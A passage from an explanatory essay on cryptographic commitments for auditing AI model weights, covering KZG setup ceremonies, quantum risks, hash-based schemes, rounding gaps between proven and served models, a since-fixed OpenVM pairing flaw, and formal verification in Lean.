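Ethereum ran a ceremony of this kind for its data sampling. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2024), it lasted 208 days in 2023 and received 141,416 contributions. Many came from linked addresses with the same owner, but repeat contributions do no harm.

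A shared fault would be more serious. If most people used a web page that generated predictable random numbers, an attacker could guess them all. The organisers therefore also accepted 14 special contributions, which used different equipment and unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dog getting its dinner.

### Parameters for a trillion weights

Ethereum's parameters are much too short for a large language model. The first of the four lists in its specification has 4,096 powers of τ, enough for one row of a weight matrix in a model like Llama-2-7B. *KZG Trusted Setup*, the documentation for one proof system in commercial use, explains that the system also needed a larger set than Ethereum's and reused one called Perpetual Powers of Tau.

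That is the largest shared set that Wang and colleagues list. Each of its 80 contributions involved 97 GB of data and took about 24 hours. The storage network Filecoin made a 77 GB set with 19 contributions of about three hours each. Its size suggests that it holds around 268 million plain powers of τ, along with other values that Filecoin's proof system needs.

A single polynomial with a trillion weights would need a trillion powers. At 48 bytes each, they would take up 48 TB, and every participant in the ceremony would have to process all of them. The developer can avoid this by splitting the weights into pieces of 2²⁸ (about 268 million) weights. Every piece can use the same 12.9 GB of parameters. The developer then publishes 3,726 commitments, which take up 179 kB.

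The auditor can still check all the pieces at once, because adding KZG commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their polynomials. Suppose the lender splits the padded list 3, 5, 2, 0 into 3 + 5X and 2 + 0X and commits to each half. To open the whole list at 4, the auditor multiplies the second commitment by 4² = 16 and adds it to the first. This gives a commitment to 35 + 5X, which equals 55 at X = 4, as the original polynomial does. With a trillion weights, the auditor combines 3,726 commitments this way, and the developer still sends one 48-byte proof.

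### What a quantum computer would break

KZG also assumes that nobody can work out x from [x]. A large enough quantum computer could do this using Shor's algorithm. The public parameters contain [τ], so one calculation would reveal τ, however many people took part in the ceremony. Anyone who knew τ could then open every commitment made with those parameters to any value.

The weights themselves would be safer. In the earlier example of a blinded commitment, a quantum computer could recover the number 5, but every possible list of weights is consistent with that number. From a commitment without blinding, it could recover f(τ), which gives a single equation in the weights. This might be enough to reveal a very small tensor but not a large one.

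Once a quantum computer exists, a developer could use it to lie about an old KZG commitment. The risk to encrypted messages is different, because an attacker can record them today and decrypt them later.

Proofs that the auditor received earlier would still be good evidence if it could show when it received them. For example, a proof recorded in a public log in 2026 would still count in 2040, because nobody could have forged it in 2026. A new proof made in 2040 about the same commitment might be worthless. A developer that wants the commitment to remain useful should therefore make a second, hash-based commitment while KZG is still secure, and prove that both contain the same weights.

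In a draft plan from November 2024, the American standards agency NIST proposed disallowing elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The plan doesn't cover polynomial commitments, but KZG depends on the same hard problem, so 2035 is a reasonable deadline for replacing it too. A register of models that will be used to settle disputes decades later should probably not rely on KZG alone.

### Hash-based commitments

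A hash-based polynomial commitment needs no secret setup, and Shor's algorithm doesn't break it. As in Song's system, each proof opens a random sample from a hash tree of the polynomial's values. The developer also has to show that these values are consistent with a polynomial of the right degree.

Wang and colleagues compare many polynomial commitment schemes, including two well-known hash-based ones, FRI and Brakedown:

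| | KZG | FRI | Brakedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | Yes | No | No |
| Size of an opening proof | One curve point | Grows with the square of the logarithm of the list's length | Grows with the square root of the length |
| Effect of doubling a list of 2²⁸ weights | None | Proof about 7% longer | Proof about 41% longer |
| Main assumption | Strong Diffie–Hellman | Secure hash function | Secure hash function |
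| Shor's algorithm breaks binding | Yes | No | No |
| Commitments can be added | Yes | No | No |

No known scheme has KZG's constant proof size and checking time without needing a secret setup. Wang and colleagues call this an open question.

Hashing is usually faster than elliptic-curve arithmetic. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* explains that committing to a 2-bit value on a curve takes about as long as committing to a 20-bit value, since both need roughly one curve operation. Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to four therefore makes the file much smaller but hardly speeds up a KZG commitment. Popular hash-based schemes have a similar limitation.

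According to Razzaq, Anthropic cites security against quantum computers as an advantage of FlashProve's hash-based design. The design also needs no setup ceremony, unlike KZG. A single KZG polynomial for the 400 billion parameters of Llama 4 Maverick would need about 19 TB of public parameters, unless the provider split it up. FlashProve's proofs are 19 MB, which is manageable for an auditor but would be a problem on a blockchain, where thousands of computers might have to download them.

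A developer can shrink a hash-based proof by making a small pairing-based proof that the large one is valid, but this brings back the problems of pairings. For example, RISC Zero, a company whose main proofs use hashes, held a ceremony with 238 contributions for a pairing-based system, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. An auditor should therefore ask about the final proof as well as the commitment.

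Ethereum's researchers are also exploring ways to replace KZG. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA* describes a hash-based data-sampling design that is meant to resist quantum computers.

Both kinds of commitment share an assumption when the proofs are non-interactive. The developer gets its random challenges from a hash function, and the usual security proofs treat the function's outputs as truly random, though no real hash function's outputs are. An auditor can avoid this assumption by choosing the challenges itself, but the resulting proof won't convince outsiders who suspect that the auditor gave the developer the challenges in advance.

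### Attacks found by AI

AI systems have started to find new attacks on cryptography. Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discusses two from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. One is against HAWK, a signature scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other is an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) covers four more papers on lattices, which Anthropic published with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

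KZG and hash-based commitments don't rely on lattices or AES, so none of these results breaks them. But a developer who opens its weight polynomial without a mask relies partly on the difficulty of a lattice problem to stop an attacker from recovering small weights from relatively few values. According to Number 10, the new results are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the work grows as problems get very large, and don't imply a practical attack. Masking the openings removes the risk.

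The pace of these discoveries is a good reason not to depend on a single assumption for decades. A developer could publish a KZG commitment and a hash-based one on the same day with little extra work, so that anyone substituting other weights would have to break both.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

Even a perfect proof may describe a slightly different model from the one customers use, because most proof systems replace floating-point numbers with scaled integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for inference but not for training, where the proof has to show that the chips performed a particular sequence of operations.

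I think rounding the weights to integers is acceptable for inference only if the auditor tests the integer model. Suppose the lender uses the weights 3.4, 5.4 and 2 to make decisions for customers, but commits to the rounded weights 3, 5 and 2. The applicant (1, 2, 3) gets a total of 20.2 from the model that customers use, and the loan is approved. The committed model gives a total of 19, which is a rejection, so the lender can produce a valid proof that it rejected an applicant it actually approved.

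In a model this simple, the lender can show when rounding can't change the decision. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.5, so it changes an applicant's total by at most half the sum of their three numbers. The applicant (4, 0, 1) has a total of 14 in the committed model and at most 16.5 in the unrounded one, so both models reject the application. The applicant (0, 4, 1) has a total of 22 in the committed model, but the unrounded model's total could be as low as 19.5, so the proof doesn't establish whether that model would approve the loan. In a large network, rounding errors pass through many layers, and such worst-case limits are usually too loose to help.

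Developers instead tend to compare average accuracy. *NANOZK*, for example, reports that the lookup tables it uses to approximate functions such as softmax cause no measurable loss of accuracy in models the size of GPT-2. This is reassuring about quality, but models with similar scores can still give different answers. Two models that each get 87% of the questions right could give different answers to up to 26% of them.

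A dishonest developer could also exploit the rounding. The developer controls how close each weight is to the boundary between two integers, so it could try to train a model that behaves well after rounding but badly before.

The simplest solution is still to serve customers the committed integer model. If the developer wants to keep serving the floating-point version, the auditor should also test that version and compare its answers with the integer model's on fresh random prompts. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on how often the two are likely to disagree on similar prompts. But the floating-point answers would come without a proof, so the auditor would have to collect them as an ordinary customer or watch the developer run the model.

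The developer could also prove the floating-point arithmetic itself, as the blueprint for training runs proposes, but this currently takes so much work that it is realistic only for small samples.

### When the code or the protocol is wrong

A design mistake can make a proof system insecure even if its setup is carried out carefully and honestly. In 2016, six people held a setup ceremony for the digital currency Zcash. The cryptographer Ariel Gabizon later found that the protocol they followed had published unnecessary values, which an attacker could have used to turn one valid proof into a proof of any statement, and so create unlimited coins.

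Mistakes in code can be just as serious. In 2026 an AI tool found one in OpenVM, a *zkVM* (a system that proves an ordinary program ran correctly). OpenVM's pairing library let a dishonest prover make any pairing equation appear true (CVE-2026-46669; Chaliasos and Pham, *AI meets Cryptography 2*, 2026).

A pairing check calculates a number f and raises it to a very large fixed power. The equation being checked is true if the result is 1. In a toy version modulo 97 with a power of 32, f = 8 gives 1, so the equation is true, while f = 5 gives 35, so it is false.

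Calculating such a large power inside a proof takes a lot of work, so OpenVM used a shortcut. In the toy version, 8 passes because it is a cube, and every cube raised to the power 32 gives 1. The prover can therefore supply the cube root, 2, and the program only has to check that 2³ = 8.

The real shortcut also lets the prover multiply f by a scaling factor. This factor must come from a restricted set of numbers that become 1 when raised to the final power, but OpenVM's library didn't check this. With f = 5, a cheating prover could supply the factor 39 and the cube root 1. The program would calculate 5 × 39 = 195, which is 1 modulo 97, and accept the false equation because 1³ is also 1.

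A KZG opening is checked with a pairing equation, so in any program that used the faulty library for this check, a developer could have exploited the flaw to open its commitment to any value. KZG's mathematics and OpenVM's main proof system were sound. OpenVM fixed the library in version 1.6.0, and Chaliasos and Pham believe that all its partners have upgraded. A proof from before the fix doesn't show whether the prover exploited the flaw, so an auditor who relied on one should ask for a new proof.

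The way they found the flaw suggests that similar ones may be hard to spot. Two rounds of searching with general-purpose AI models produced many warnings but nothing an attacker could exploit. The specialised tool, zkao, ran for more than nine and a half hours before it reported the flaw, which people then confirmed. Chaliasos and Pham point out that two pieces of code can each be secure alone but insecure together, so reviewing them separately isn't enough.

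### Checking the code with proofs

FlashProve's developers tried to reduce this risk with Lean. They proved that honest proofs pass, that false ones fail except with a tiny probability, and that the proofs hide the weights. Pogorelec reports that they also wrote two programs for checking proofs. The first, in C++, is fast enough for everyday use. The second, in Lean, is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every test proof.

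Anthropic acknowledges that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they have the same meaning as the paper. No part of the program that makes the proofs is formally verified.

This last gap matters more to the developer than to the auditor. A bug in the proof-making program can't make a correct checking program accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights, for example by reusing a random mask. A developer with a valuable model would want an independent review of that program before using it.

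Other teams have found the same gap between theorems and code. VEIL adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, and Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, puts the prover's overhead at about 3%. The method relies on thirty pages of new arguments, which Anthropic's model Claude helped to formalise in Lean. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues warn in *VEIL* that people still have to check whether the formal statements match the paper and any software based on it.

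Axiom narrowed the gap for parts of OpenVM by extracting the equations directly from the production code. Its AI system then proved in Lean that these equations correctly compute two standard hash functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) goes further in one respect. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form, which is what computers run, and also found bugs that people had missed for years.

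These methods still leave some things to trust. For SP1, a formally verified zkVM, the Ethereum Foundation lists them as the theorem statements, the official description of how the processor should behave, and the tools that translate the code into Lean. If a theorem leaves out a necessary condition, such as the check on OpenVM's scaling factor, the software will be unsafe even if a computer has verified the proof.
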